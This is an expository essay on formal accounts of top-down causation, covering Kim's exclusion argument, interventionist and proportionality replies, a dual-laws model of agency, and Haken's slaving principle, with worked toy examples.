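# Formal accounts of top-down causation and the origin of goals

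## Levels, higher-level variables and the idea of top-down causation

Top-down, or downward, causation is the idea that the state or organisation of a whole system affects what its parts do. It seems plain in everyday cases, such as governments making laws and drivers stopping at stop signs (*Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, 2017). In physics, McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, describes a gas behind a piston in a thermally insulated cylinder. Collisions between the molecules determine the pressure and push on the piston, so influence appears to run from the parts up to the whole. Pushing the piston slowly inwards raises the molecules' average kinetic energy, which looks like influence in the other direction.

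It is hard to say what the whole contributes. Pressure is not an extra ingredient in the cylinder alongside the molecules. Critics object that higher levels are only patterns that the lower-level dynamics produce, and that patterns cannot cause anything. Since about 2008, physicists, biologists and information theorists have tried to answer this objection with exact definitions. Some also hope to explain how purposeless matter came to pursue goals.

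McKenzie uses "level" to mean a stratum of nature, such as chemistry or cell biology, with its own entities, properties and interactions, which scientists can describe largely without reference to other strata. Most of the formal work needs only two levels, a micro level of parts and a macro level of the whole. A system of three parts is enough to show how the two levels are related.

### Three parts and their parity

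Consider a system of three parts, each of which is either 0 or 1 at any moment. The micro state, written x, is the state of all the parts at one time. For example, 011 means that the first part is 0 and the other two are 1. There are eight possible micro states. A macro variable, written V, is a quantity computed from the micro state. Two examples are the number of ones and the parity, which is even if the number of ones is even (zero included) and odd otherwise. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) builds its simplest examples on parity, and *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses a version with three binary parts.

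A coarse-graining is a rule that groups many micro states into one macro state. Grouping by parity puts 000, 011, 101 and 110 together as "even", and 001, 010, 100 and 111 together as "odd". Grouping the same eight micro states by their number of ones gives four groups, with one, three, three and one members. The system does not determine which grouping to use, and much of the later argument concerns what makes one grouping better than another.

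Parity supervenes on the three parts, which means that it cannot change unless at least one of them changes. The parts can change without changing the parity, as when 000 becomes 011. Rosas and colleagues define supervenience statistically. In their definition, a macro variable is supervenient if it doesn't help someone who already knows the complete micro state at a given time to predict later states. This also covers noisy readings, such as a gauge that misreports the parity one time in ten.

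The dynamics is a rule for how the present micro state leads to the next one. A deterministic rule gives each micro state a single successor, x(t+1) = f(x(t)). A random rule gives each micro state a probability for each possible successor, p(x(t+1) | x(t)). Two random rules from Rosas and colleagues are useful here.

Under the parity-keeping rule, the next micro state has the same parity as the present one with a fixed probability, say 0.9, and all states within each parity are equally likely. If the present state is 011, which is even, each of the four even states follows with probability 0.225 and each of the four odd states with probability 0.025.

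Under the parity-copying rule, the first part becomes 1 if the present parity is even and 0 if it is odd, while fair coin tosses set the other two parts. From 011 the system goes to 100, 101, 110 or 111, each with probability 1/4. An engineer could build this system from ordinary logic gates wired to the three parts, with a random source for the coin tosses.

### Intervention and mutual information

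One way to test whether the parity affects the first part under the copying rule is to intervene, which means setting a variable from outside and seeing what changes. Observation alone is a weaker guide. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Suppose the three-part system is in state 011 and an experimenter sets the third part to 0. The state is now 010, the parity is odd, and the first part becomes 0 at the next step instead of 1.

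Intervening on the parity itself is less straightforward, because the experimenter can change it only by changing the parts. Four different micro states are odd, and "set the parity to odd" does not specify which of them to produce. Under the copying rule the choice makes no difference, since all four have the same effect on the next value of the first part. If a rule gave 001 and 111 different effects, the choice would matter, and odd parity would have no single effect.

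Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Two coins show the calculation. Before anyone looks, a fair coin B carries 1 bit of uncertainty, written H(B) = 1. The uncertainty that remains once one has seen coin A is H(B|A), and the mutual information is the difference:

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A).

If someone tosses the coins separately, seeing A leaves the full bit of uncertainty about B, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If someone glues the coins together so that they always show the same face, seeing A leaves no uncertainty about B, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If they match nine times in ten, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

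If all eight micro states are equally likely at the start, the present and next parity under the parity-keeping rule behave exactly like that last pair of coins, so the present parity carries roughly 0.53 bits of information about the next parity. Yet no single part carries any information about the next value of any part, itself included. Under the copying rule, the three parts together carry 1 bit about the next value of the first part. No single part or pair carries any, because any missing part is as likely to make the total even as odd. Information that several variables carry jointly but none carries alone is called synergy, and one of the main formal definitions of downward causation uses it.

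*Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) treats mutual information between two variables as the strength of the evidence that they are coupled, which need not mean that one is transmitting anything to the other. The result can be read causally if the probabilities describe what happens under interventions and some further technical conditions hold. If the probabilities come from passive observation, the result generally supports only a claim about prediction, unless investigators have measured all the relevant variables. That condition holds for the three imaginary switches but rarely for a brain.

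Mediano and colleagues also accept that the results depend on what one counts as a part. One can describe the three-part system just as completely by its first part, its second part and its parity, since these determine the third part. The parity is then itself a part, and it carries the whole bit alone. They defend this dependence as appropriate to a theory about parts and wholes. However, a claim of downward causation in this sense is therefore always relative to a division into parts, and that division needs a justification.

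### Causation and constitution

When the experimenter changes 011 to 010, the parity becomes odd at once. The system's oddness consists in its parts being 0, 1 and 0. Philosophers call this relation constitution, meaning that the parts make up the whole at one instant. Causation, on the usual scientific understanding, takes time, so the odd parity is not an effect of the change. The change does have an effect one step later, when the first part becomes 0.

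Mediano and colleagues argue that supervenience is compatible with higher-level influence because the two concern different times. Supervenience relates the macro variable to the micro state at a single moment, whereas the macro variable's predictive power concerns later moments.

Downward causation looks incoherent when this difference is ignored. Schmietendorf (2026), in *How causal is “circular causality”?*, recounts the standard objection to an example from the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, in which water molecules moving in a circle give rise to a vortex that at the same time makes them move in a circle. If causes of causes are themselves causes, the motion of the molecules causes itself. Separating the times removes the circularity. The molecules' motions at one moment constitute the vortex at that moment, and the vortex then influences where each molecule goes next. Some philosophers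 instead accept that causes and effects can occur at the same instant. Robert Bishop does so for the rolling cells that form in a heated fluid, though Schmietendorf judges that this view still lacks the metaphysical framework it needs.

Placing the effect later than its cause leaves part of the problem unsolved. She distinguishes the contested idea, that a whole acts on the very parts that realise it, from ordinary large-scale causation, as when a stone breaks a window and so disrupts molecular bonds in the glass. In the contested case, the vortex at a given moment is an arrangement of molecules, so one can still ask whether the molecules alone fully cause the later effect. This question is the core of what philosophers call the exclusion argument.

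### Where the idea came from

Sperry, who worked at the California Institute of Technology, writes in *Mind-Brain Interaction* (1980) that the idea came to him in the spring of 1964, while he was preparing a lecture on the evolution of the brain. Most neuroscientists then held that nerve cells and their activity could fully explain brain function, so conscious experience had no causal role. At a conference that year, the physiologist John Eccles asked him why we have to be conscious at all. Sperry's answer, which he published in 1965, was that conscious states are properties of the brain process as a whole, and that these properties shape the pattern in which the cells fire.

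Sperry explained this with the example of a wheel rolling downhill. The wheel carries its atoms along a path that depends on the properties of the whole wheel, regardless of what each atom would have done by itself. He also compared the brain to a television set. Electronics cannot explain why one character strikes another on channel 4, yet the programme determines the flow of electrons through the set. He admitted that the analogy is imperfect, because a television programme comes from a studio and a brain largely programmes itself. He insisted that the whole and its parts control each other, and that the mental level breaks no law of physiology.

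His reasons were moral as well as scientific. He thought that a science that gave the mind no causal role degraded human values, and he wanted people's choices to follow from their own wishes, memories and values, even in a fully deterministic world. *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism* (2026) describes his aim as saving volition and free will from epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states are by-products without effects. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* (2024) summarises an analysis by the psychologist Alan Baumeister, who found the theory dogmatic and philosophically inconsistent.

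The term "downward causation" is usually credited to the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who used it in the title of a 1974 paper, *Downward Causation in Hierarchically Organized Biological Systems*. Hodgson (2011), in *Downward Causation*, instead traces it to Sperry's papers of the 1960s. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Downward Causation*, Campbell's principle is that processes at the lower level of a hierarchy are restrained by the laws of the higher level and conform to them. Campbell was mainly interested in blind variation and selective retention, the Darwinian process that he saw behind all gains in knowledge. His best-known example of downward causation was the jaw of a termite, which natural selection has fitted to its task.

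Sperry asked how a wish that a person already has can move nerve cells, while Campbell asked how a long history of selection gives an organism parts that suit its way of life. Both gave people reason to hope that downward causation would make purpose scientifically respectable, but solving Sperry's problem would not solve Campbell's.

*Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger, 2007), one of the first attempts to turn the idea into a research programme, has the same gap. It describes higher levels as setting the context for lower-level processes, and concentrates on feedback control in living cells. It treats two biochemical operations as equivalent if both give the same outcome relative to "an established goal". One example is the enzyme RNase P, which has markedly different structures in two species of bacteria. Each version can replace the other in living cells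 without loss of function under standard growth conditions. Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger also speak of teleological causation, or causation directed at an end. But their definition takes the goal as given, so it can help explain how a cell attains a goal by several routes, but not why the cell has that goal.

### Constraint, goal pursuit and goal origin

Writers on the subject often conflate three claims: that a whole constrains its parts, that a system pursues a goal, and that something explains why the system has that goal. Simple cases are enough to show that these claims are distinct.

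A water molecule in a whirlpool above a drain travels in a circle, as it would not in still water, because the flow around it restricts where it can go. This kind of constraint does not require a goal. If someone partly closes the drain, the rotation slows and stays slow, and nothing in the water acts to restore the earlier speed. The whirlpool does re-form after someone stirs it with a stick, so recovering from some disturbances is not enough for having a goal. The parity-keeping rule is a more exact example of constraint without a goal. The present parity restricts the next state of the parts, since four of the eight micro states share 90 per cent of the probability. But if an outside push turns an even parity odd, the system preserves the odd parity just as well as it preserved the even one, so there is no particular parity to which it returns.

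A thermostat set to 20°C pursues a goal in the sense that it maintains a certain outcome despite disturbances. If somebody opens a window, the room cools, the switch closes, and the heater runs until the room is back at 20°C. The sensor, switch and heater explain how this happens, but not why the temperature is 20°C rather than 17°C. Two thermostats with identical wiring can have different settings because somebody turned one of the dials. The device regulates temperature at all because somebody designed it to.

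The three-part system can have a goal of the same modest kind if its first part flips whenever the parity is odd and nothing changes whenever it is even. From 010 the system moves to 110 and stays there, and if a disturbance then flips any one part, the parity is even again one step later. If "odd" and "even" are exchanged in the rule, the system restores odd parity just as reliably. Knowing either rule completely, and being able to calculate every influence of the whole on the parts, would still not explain why the system has that rule rather than the other. A person chose the thermostat's setting and the rule for the three switches. For organisms such as bacteria, whose goals no one chose, the candidate explanations are natural selection and the organism's own work of keeping itself in existence.

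## The argument that higher levels have no causal work left to do

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if the parts of a system are enough to cause what happens next, the whole has nothing left to cause. He was arguing against nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical events without being identical to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one. The release of neurotransmitters where her nerves meet her muscles also made her arm move, and that release had physical causes of its own. If those causes were sufficient, it is unclear what her wanting a peach added. The same question applies to what the parity of three switches adds to the switches themselves, or what a vortex adds to its molecules.

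### Kim's premises

Suppose that a macro variable V at one moment causes some part of the system to change at the next. V supervenes on the micro state x, so x determines the value of V. According to the second premise, the change in the part has a sufficient physical cause, and x is the obvious candidate. The third premise is that an event does not have two sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when a lit match and a lightning strike set fire to a house at the same moment. V and x are not such a case, because V depends on x and cannot produce the effect independently. If V is also distinct from x, as nonreductive physicalists hold, then only x causes the change.

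The argument also counts against causation between macro variables. Under the parity-keeping rule, the present parity seems to cause the next parity. The next micro state determines the next parity at the same instant, so the present parity can make the next parity odd only by bringing about one of the four odd micro states. Macro-to-macro causation therefore requires macro-to-micro causation, which the argument has just ruled out.

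Each premise has critics. One objection to supervenience is that some higher-level facts depend on more than the present state of the parts. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery have the same parts in the same arrangement and differ only in who printed them. The usual reply is to add the surroundings and the history to the base. This saves supervenience, and it does not help defenders of downward causation, since a vending machine treats the two notes alike. In most formal accounts, supervenience is true by definition because they compute V from x.

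The second premise has a weaker form, completeness, on which every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and a stronger form, closure, on which physical events have only physical causes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers avoid closure because it appears to exclude nonreductive physicalism from the start. If physics turns out to be random, the premise can be restated as the claim that earlier physical events fix the probability of each later one. Defenders of completeness appeal to the conservation of energy and momentum and to the success of neuroscience. Neuroscience probably provides more of the support, because conservation laws constrain total energy and momentum without identifying the cause of any particular event.

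Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, object that physics does not contain the idea of a cause. The equation f = ma lets one calculate force from acceleration as easily as acceleration from force, although in practice people apply a force to change an acceleration and can rarely do the opposite. In physics, earlier states determine later ones. In their view, Kim mistakes this determination for causation, and closure is not a principle of physics. Kim had anticipated something like this objection. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, quotes his 1998 denial that the problem needs strict laws or a mechanical conception of causality. Kim thought that it came from the ordinary idea of causal explanation. One can also restate the premise in the causal language that Ohmura and Kuniyoshi prefer, which seems a sufficient reply: anyone who sets the complete micro state from outside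 has thereby set everything that bears on the next one.

The third premise is the most disputed. Compatibilists say that two sufficient causes are a problem only when they are independent, because then it is a coincidence that both occur. A desire depends on the neural activity that realises it, so their occurring together is no coincidence, and both can be causes. Kim's side replies that if the neural activity is sufficient, calling the desire a cause as well does not give it any causal work of its own. Both sides can be right, because the whole can be called a cause even if it adds nothing to what the complete state of the parts already does.

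Kim never denied that wholes have powers that their parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can hold down a tarpaulin that none of its atoms could hold down alone. His argument compares V with the complete micro state, not with each part separately. The parity of three switches can therefore have an effect that no single switch has, without adding to the effect of the three switches together.

### Changing the whole by intervention

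James Woodward, a philosopher of science, defends downward causation with a different, interventionist account of causes, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Physiologists can hold the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at a chosen value and watch the ion channels in the membrane open or close. The voltage depends on where a huge number of ions are, while each channel is a single molecular structure. By Woodward's standard, the voltage's effect on the channels is downward causation, even though a full description of the ions would also account for the result.

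Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that Woodward's own definition of an intervention does not permit this. Under that definition, an intervention on X may affect Y only through X. Under the copying rule, an experimenter who makes the parity odd by flipping the third switch also changes the micro state. If the micro state is itself a cause of the first switch's next value, the flip affects that value by a route that bypasses the parity. Every other way of changing the parity has the same problem, so no proper intervention on the parity exists.

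Woodward answered in 2015 by relaxing the definition. He argued that experimenters need not hold a variable's base fixed, because changing the variable without changing its base is impossible, not merely difficult. Baumgartner objects that the relaxed test gives a positive result whether V has any causal effect or merely accompanies x. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, also reject the relaxation. They require a higher-level cause that someone could change without directly altering the base, and a mechanism that then transmits its influence to the lower level.

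Baumgartner is right that no experiment separates the two hypotheses. Woodward can reply that scientists therefore don't need the word "cause" to mark any difference between them. Experiments can still show whether V has the same effect however the parts realise it. The parity under the copying rule passes this test. Total cholesterol fails because it is a sum over several kinds of particle, including LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which does not, so raising the total by a tenth has no single effect on the heart.

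### Causes that fit their effects

In 1992, Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what the effect needed and nothing more. His example was a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the bird peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too, so redness is the better candidate for the cause. In 2009, Christian List and Peter Menzies developed a related account in which a cause makes a difference to its effect, meaning that the effect occurs when the cause is present and would not have occurred in the closest situations where the cause is absent.

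This can reverse Kim's conclusion. Under the copying rule, the state 011 leads to a 1 in the first position, and so would 000, 101 or 110. Having an even number of 1s therefore made a difference, but being in exactly the state 011 did not if the system could easily have been in one of the others. List and Menzies conclude that the higher level sometimes excludes the lower, and that one has to examine each system to find out whether it does. For example, if the rule sent 000 to a 0 instead, evenness would no longer guarantee the effect.

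The verdict depends on which alternatives count as closest. Flipping any one switch of 011 makes the parity odd, so if only those three neighbours count, "being 011" also makes a difference. Kim can also reply that "the state is 000, 011, 101 or 110" is a statement about micro states, and that it fits the effect exactly as well as "the parity is even" because the two describe the same condition. Proportionality gives a reason to group the micro states in a particular way, but it does not show that the group acts in addition to its members.

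Carl Craver and William Bechtel proposed in 2007 that we can keep talking in top-down terms without accepting top-down causes. In their analysis, such talk mixes two familiar relations, constitution and causation. Suppose someone runs for a bus and her muscle cells take up more glucose. Her running consists partly in the contraction of those cells, which is constitution. Each cell's contraction then makes it take up glucose, which is ordinary causation at the level of cells. On this account, the runner does not act as a cause on her own cells, so Kim's exclusion argument has no top-down cause to rule out.

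The proposal needs a way to tell which parts constitute an activity. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) describe a widely accepted test, due to Craver, which counts a part's activity as a constituent if ideal interventions on the whole change that activity and changes in that activity can change the whole. But Baumgartner's earlier objection, that nobody can intervene on a whole separately from its parts, applies here too. Molina Marchese (2026) argues that philosophers who explain by mechanisms generally end up treating the kinds studied by psychology and similar sciences as reducible to those mechanisms, which for the mind means brain states. Sperry would have regarded this reduction as a defeat, but it is no problem for a physicist who only wants to describe how water moves in a vortex.

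### The argument as algebra

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, who work at the University of Tokyo, turn the exclusion argument into a short proof, which they call Lemma 1. Suppose that the next micro state depends on the present micro state and also on a macro variable:

x(t+1) = p(x(t), V(t)), where V(t) = b(x(t)).

The second equation expresses supervenience, since b is a rule that computes V from x. Substituting it into the first gives

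x(t+1) = p(x(t), b(x(t))) = p′(x(t)).

The new rule p′ contains only x. For example, the parity-copying rule sets the first switch to 1 if the parity is even. Written in terms of the individual switches, the rule is x₁(t+1) = 1 + x₁(t) + x₂(t) + x₃(t), keeping only the remainder after division by 2. For the state 011, which has even parity, the sum is 3 and the remainder is 1, as it should be. This version gives the same predictions without mentioning parity.

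Ohmura and colleagues conclude that V is an epiphenomenon. They add that a macro variable's success in prediction is not evidence against this, and they apply the point to information-theoretic work such as that of Rosas and colleagues. They say the lemma is compatible with living things having mechanisms that respond to coarse quantities such as temperature, acidity and osmotic pressure, but that these quantities have no autonomy and so do not affect the argument. This sets aside many of the biological cases that persuade people of downward causation.

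Lemma 1 shows that a complete description can leave out V, but concluding that V is powerless also requires the exclusion premise. One could equally well keep the parity in the rule and remove the third switch, since the parity and the other two switches determine it, yet nobody would conclude that the third switch does nothing. The reason for treating the parity differently is that the switches make it up, rather than the other way round, and that reason comes from Kim's picture of how the levels are related.

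### The dual-laws model

Ohmura and colleagues accept the lemma and then look for something at the higher level that the parts below do not determine. Their dual-laws model has two or more networks of neurons, each of which turns an input into an output. The connection strengths and activity of the neurons are the base, and the function that each network computes supervenes on them. Each network also has a number that serves as its symbol.

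A sequence of symbols specifies the order in which to apply the networks, and a pair of sequences specifies the two sides of an equation. The pair [1, 2] and [2, 1], for example, means that applying the networks in either order gives the same result. The system feeds an input through both sides and subtracts one output from the other. The difference is the error, which a feedback controller reduces by adjusting the neurons. The sequences change according to their own law, slowly enough for the controller to settle between changes. Each change produces a new equation and therefore a new error, which the controller then reduces. On this account, the change of sequence is the cause, and feedback control is the mechanism that transmits it.

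A toy version has one adjustable number, a. Network F multiplies its input by a, and network G adds 2. The input is always 1, and a starts at 3. The first equation requires that applying G and then F give the same result as applying F and then G. The left side is 3 × (1 + 2) = 9 and the right side is 3 + 2 = 5, so the error is 4. If the controller lowers a by a quarter of the error at each step, a goes from 3 to 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, and approaches 1, where both sides equal 3. The sequences then change, and the new equation requires that applying G twice give the same result as applying F once. The left side is 5 and the right side is 1, so the error is again 4, but this time the controller must raise a. It goes from 1 to 2, then 2.75, and approaches 5.

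The number a does not affect which equation is in force. According to Ohmura and colleagues, this independence lets the model escape Lemma 1. An experimenter could replace the sequence while leaving every neuron as it was, and the neurons would change only afterwards, through the controller. The model therefore meets the condition that Baumgartner said no macro variable could meet. The law that changes the sequences is essential because, they say, if the equation never changes, the lemma applies and the higher level is an epiphenomenon again. By that standard, the higher level in a thermostat with a fixed dial has no causal power.

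### Where the sequence is stored

Any machine that someone could build has to store the sequence in something. In the toy version, let one memory cell hold 0 for the first equation and 1 for the second. The whole machine then follows an ordinary rule. If the cell holds 0, the next a is a − (2a − 2)/4. If it holds 1, the next a is a + (5 − a)/4. The cell's next value depends on its present value and perhaps on a clock. The complete micro state consists of a, the cell and any clock, and its rule can be stated without mentioning functions, equations or symbols. Lemma 1 applies to this state as it did to the three switches.

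The wording of the lemma leaves little room for doubt that the sequence depends on the machine, even though it is independent of the neurons in the networks. In the January paper, the base covers only those neurons, and the rule in the lemma has a second term for everything outside the base. The memory cell is outside the base, so the second term already covers it.

Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the model is physically implementable, breaks no law of physics, and preserves the causal closure of the physical world. They object that Kim confuses this closure with the closure of a single level. They are right that the neurons in the networks do not form a closed system, since what happens to them depends on the sequence. But the same is true of any part of a machine that another part influences, such as a heater that a thermostat switches on and off.

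Two companion papers address the storage question more directly. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2025) grants that the model becomes a single-level system when written in the language of physics, and that the physical states representing the sequence help to determine how it changes. *Causal Stance* also grants that the higher level includes further physical entities that select and order the functions. The papers' remaining defence is that physics cannot express the direction of causation. They claim that changing the sequence changes the neurons, but not the other way round.

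The causation in the model does have a direction, but it runs from a memory cell to some neurons. Both are collections of physical parts, and neither is part of the other. The neurons do make up the functions in the equation, so the controller compares wholes and adjusts their parts. But at every step, the current state of those neurons and the memory cell determines the error. The model describes one part of a machine resetting the target for another, a kind of causation that Craver and Bechtel accept and Kim does not dispute.

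Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) offer a separate defence in *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback control*. They say Kim's argument does not cover their model because he considered a single higher-level entity, not a level with several elements. Lemma 1 weakens this defence because it covers any number of higher-level functions at once.

### Four levels of agency

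The January paper uses the model to define agency and sort it into four levels: goal-directedness, goal-switching, goal-generating and agent-determinism. The toy machine can illustrate the first three. While the memory cell stays at 0, the machine is goal-directed, because *a* returns to 1 after a disturbance. When the cell changes to 1, the machine switches goals. With a larger memory and a law that rearranged the symbols, it could generate a goal by setting itself an equation that nobody had written down. At the fourth level, the system's behaviour also follows a law that belongs to the agent. The paper identifies this law with the "I" that starts an action, and says that debates about free will and moral responsibility usually assume this level of agency.

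The goals in the model are always relations, such as two orders of operation giving the same result. The model excludes fixed values, such as a particular joint angle, on the ground that scales of measurement come from social agreement and a system cannot set them for itself. This seems too strict, because a human body holds its temperature near 37°C without depending on any scale of measurement.

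They acknowledge a larger gap. One of the conditions for agency that they adopt from earlier work is that the system determine its own goals, and they admit that it is not yet fully clear how a system fixes "meaningful" goals internally. The model can produce new equations without limit, but so could a law that shuffled symbols by tossing coins. Someone who knows the law can explain why the machine is now pursuing the second equation and not the first, whereas a thermostat's wiring does not explain why its dial is set where it is. The model does not explain why the machine has that law. There is also no experimental evidence yet for the model in brains. They say that intervening on a sequence in a real brain would be difficult, and they suggest starting with simulations and robots.

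### What a formal account can still show

If the exclusion argument stands, we cannot use any definition of downward causation to show that V affects the parts in some way that x does not. We can still use one to establish facts about how the parts act together. Grasso and Albantakis (2021) describe a common intuition, which they call causal reductionism, that if we know what causes each element to do what it does, we know all we need to predict the system. This is correct for the copying rule, but only because the rule for the first switch already refers to all three switches. Measures of synergy quantify this kind of joint dependence.

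A formal account can also show that some details of x make no difference. Under the copying rule, for instance, it does not matter which of the four even states the system is in. When this is true, an engineer can control the outcome through V without knowing x, and can replace the parts with others that preserve V. These are facts about the dynamics that an investigator could get wrong.

Kim's third premise concerns sufficient causes at a single time. Kim deliberately allows for causal chains, in which one event causes a second, which then causes a third. The history that gave Campbell's termite its jaw is such a chain, and the physical causes at work in the jaw today do not exclude it. The exclusion argument therefore matters much more for Sperry's question about present wishes than for Campbell's question about origins.

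## How constraints and collective variables restrict the parts

Mechanics has an exact notion of constraint that doesn't involve minds, goals or levels. One example is a bead that slides without friction around a fixed circular wire lying flat on a table. Without the wire, the bead would travel in a straight line, but the wire constantly pushes it sideways, so it travels in a circle. For a 10-gram bead moving at 1 metre per second around a circle of radius 0.5 metres, the push is mv²/r = 0.01 × 1²/0.5 = 0.02 newtons. The push is always at right angles to the motion, so it does no work, and the bead's kinetic energy stays at ½mv² = 0.005 joules. The wire determines the bead's path without supplying energy or breaking any law of motion.

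The wire's force is the ordinary electrical repulsion between atoms. This removes one worry about top-down causation, that a whole could direct its parts only by adding a force unknown to physics.

The wire does no work on the bead as long as it stays still. If someone moves the wire, it can push the bead and give it energy, just as the moving piston in McKenzie's cylinder heats the gas. A constraint also counts as fixed only for a limited time. In *Biocosmology*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) compare how long a constraint lasts with how long a system takes to settle among the states the constraint allows. If the system settles long before the constraint fails, it behaves almost as if the other states did not exist. One of their examples is a white dwarf, a burnt-out star that cannot release its last store of energy unless it collides with something or draws in matter.

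However, the bead is not part of the wire. *How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems* requires that what downward causation affects be a proper part of the higher-level cause, which excludes patterns imposed from outside, such as an environmental gradient. By that test, the wire's effect on the bead is not downward causation, because the wire is a separate object.

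### Boundary conditions

The physiologist Denis Noble extends the idea of constraint to the conditions that scientists must add to an equation before they can solve it. For example, once the temperatures along a metal rod have stopped changing, they obey d²T/dx² = 0, so T = A + Bx. The equation makes temperature vary linearly along the rod but does not determine A and B. If one end sits in ice water at 0°C and the other in boiling water at 100°C, then A is 0, B is 100 (with x as a fraction of the rod's length), and the middle is at 50°C.

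In *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* (2019), Noble, Tasaki and colleagues identify upward causation with the equations for the parts, and downward causation with the initial and boundary conditions that higher levels set. They find more than 100 constants in the most complete models of muscle, each reflecting such a condition. They also describe identical twins, one a long-distance runner and the other a weightlifter, whose bodies came to look very different. The equations for an athlete's muscle fibres stay much the same, but training changes the conditions under which they apply. Noble and colleagues add that some conditions come from lower levels, such as the random knocks that water molecules give to everything in a cell.

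Noble concludes that no level of an organism has a privileged causal role. *New lessons from biology for economics and business* draws the stronger conclusion that causal closure requires the conditions set by higher levels, and that higher and lower levels act on each other simultaneously.

The mathematical point is correct, but it doesn't refute Kim, whose argument never relied on equations alone. The complete micro state at one moment supplies the initial conditions. If it includes the molecules of a cell's membrane, it also supplies the conditions at the cell's surface, and only the surroundings remain to be added. Boundary conditions are still useful for explaining why two cells that obey the same equations behave differently, since the explanation must lie in the conditions. Cells build many of these constraints themselves, including the membrane. Some biologists call this closure of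 constraints and base an account of goals on it.

### The slaving principle

The wire and the membrane are in place before the processes that they restrict. The German physicist Hermann Haken studied patterns that arise from the activity of the parts and then regulate it. A minimal model has two variables:

dq/dt = λq − aqs

ds/dt = −βs + bq²

q is the size of the pattern, and s is another quantity that responds to it. On their own, q would grow at the rate λ and s would decay at the rate β. The pattern increases s through the term bq², and s slows the pattern's growth through the term −aqs.

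Suppose that β is much larger than λ. Over a short time q hardly changes, so we can treat it as constant in the second equation, which then has the solution

s(t) = bq²/β + (s(0) − bq²/β)e^(−βt).

The last term soon vanishes and leaves s = bq²/β. For instance, let λ = 0.1, β = 10 and a = b = 1. After half a unit of time, less than 1 per cent of any initial discrepancy in s remains, while q has grown by at most about 5 per cent. From then on s keeps up with q, and anyone who knows q can calculate s. Substituting this value of s into the first equation gives

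dq/dt = λq − (ab/β)q³.

This step, which physicists call adiabatic elimination, reduces the two equations to one. With the same numbers, the equation is dq/dt = 0.1q − 0.1q³, and q stops changing at 0, 1 and −1. Zero is unstable, because any small disturbance grows. The system settles at one of the two attractors, q = 1 or q = −1, depending on the sign of the first disturbance, with s = 0.1 in both cases. If λ were negative, the pattern would die out.

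Haken called q an order parameter and said that it "slaves" s. *On the Concept of Dynamical Reduction* (2019) describes his principle as slow modes slaving fast ones, and notes that such a reduction generally needs widely separated timescales. The fast variables must also settle. For the simplest case, *Asymmetric Adaptivity induces Recurrent Synchronization in Complex Networks* (2021) requires that they reach a stable equilibrium when the slow variables are held fixed.

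Without the separation, the principle fails even in this small model. Near the resting values q² = λβ/(ab) and s = λ/a, disturbances change at rates μ that satisfy μ² + βμ + 2λβ = 0. If β is less than 8λ, the solutions are complex numbers, so q and s oscillate as they settle. With β = 0.1 instead of 10, the same value of q occurs with several different values of s, so q alone does not determine s.

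### Which variable controls which

When β is large, intervening on q affects s far more than intervening on s affects q. Suppose the system is at rest at q = 1 and s = 0.1. If an experimenter doubles s, it falls back almost at once, and q dips by only about 1 per cent. If the experimenter halves q instead, s drops by three quarters within half a unit of time and takes about 16 units to climb back to 0.09. An engineer can therefore decide where to intervene by finding out which variable is slow.

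But q also depends on s. If a were zero, q would grow without limit. Doubling b, which makes s more sensitive to the pattern, lowers the resting value of q, the supposed master, from 1 to about 0.71 but leaves s, the supposed slave, at 0.1. q can stop growing only when s reaches λ/a, so it settles at whatever value keeps s there. Haken called this mutual dependence circular causality.

A laser is the standard physical example. Mirrors send light back and forth through atoms, and an outside source, the pump, keeps supplying the atoms with energy. Passing light can make an excited atom emit more light in step with it. When the pump is weak, light escapes faster than the atoms add to it, and the atoms emit out of step with one another. Above a threshold pump strength, a single wave grows and brings their emission into step. In the simplest model, q is the amplitude of this wave, λ is the rate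 at which it gains energy minus the rate at which it loses energy, and s is the amount by which the light has reduced the number of excited atoms. The brightness of the light is proportional to q², which gives the term bq². As the number of excited atoms falls, the wave grows more slowly, until gain and loss balance.

In the same mathematics, light can be either the slow variable that others follow or the fast variable that follows. *Emulating the local Kuramoto model with an injection-locked photonic crystal laser array* (2020) treats two laser fields as order parameters for the light in a third cavity that links them. The light in the third cavity decays quickly and follows the two lasers, so it can be eliminated from the equations. In the continuous superradiant laser, light escapes quickly and the atoms change slowly, so the light follows the atoms. According to *Instabilities of the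 continuous superradiant laser* (2026), eliminating the light is no longer valid when the atoms together emit into the cavity faster than light leaks out of it. The atoms then have time to reabsorb the light, and the laser begins to pulse. Slaving therefore depends on which variable is slow, and the slow variable need not be a property of the whole.

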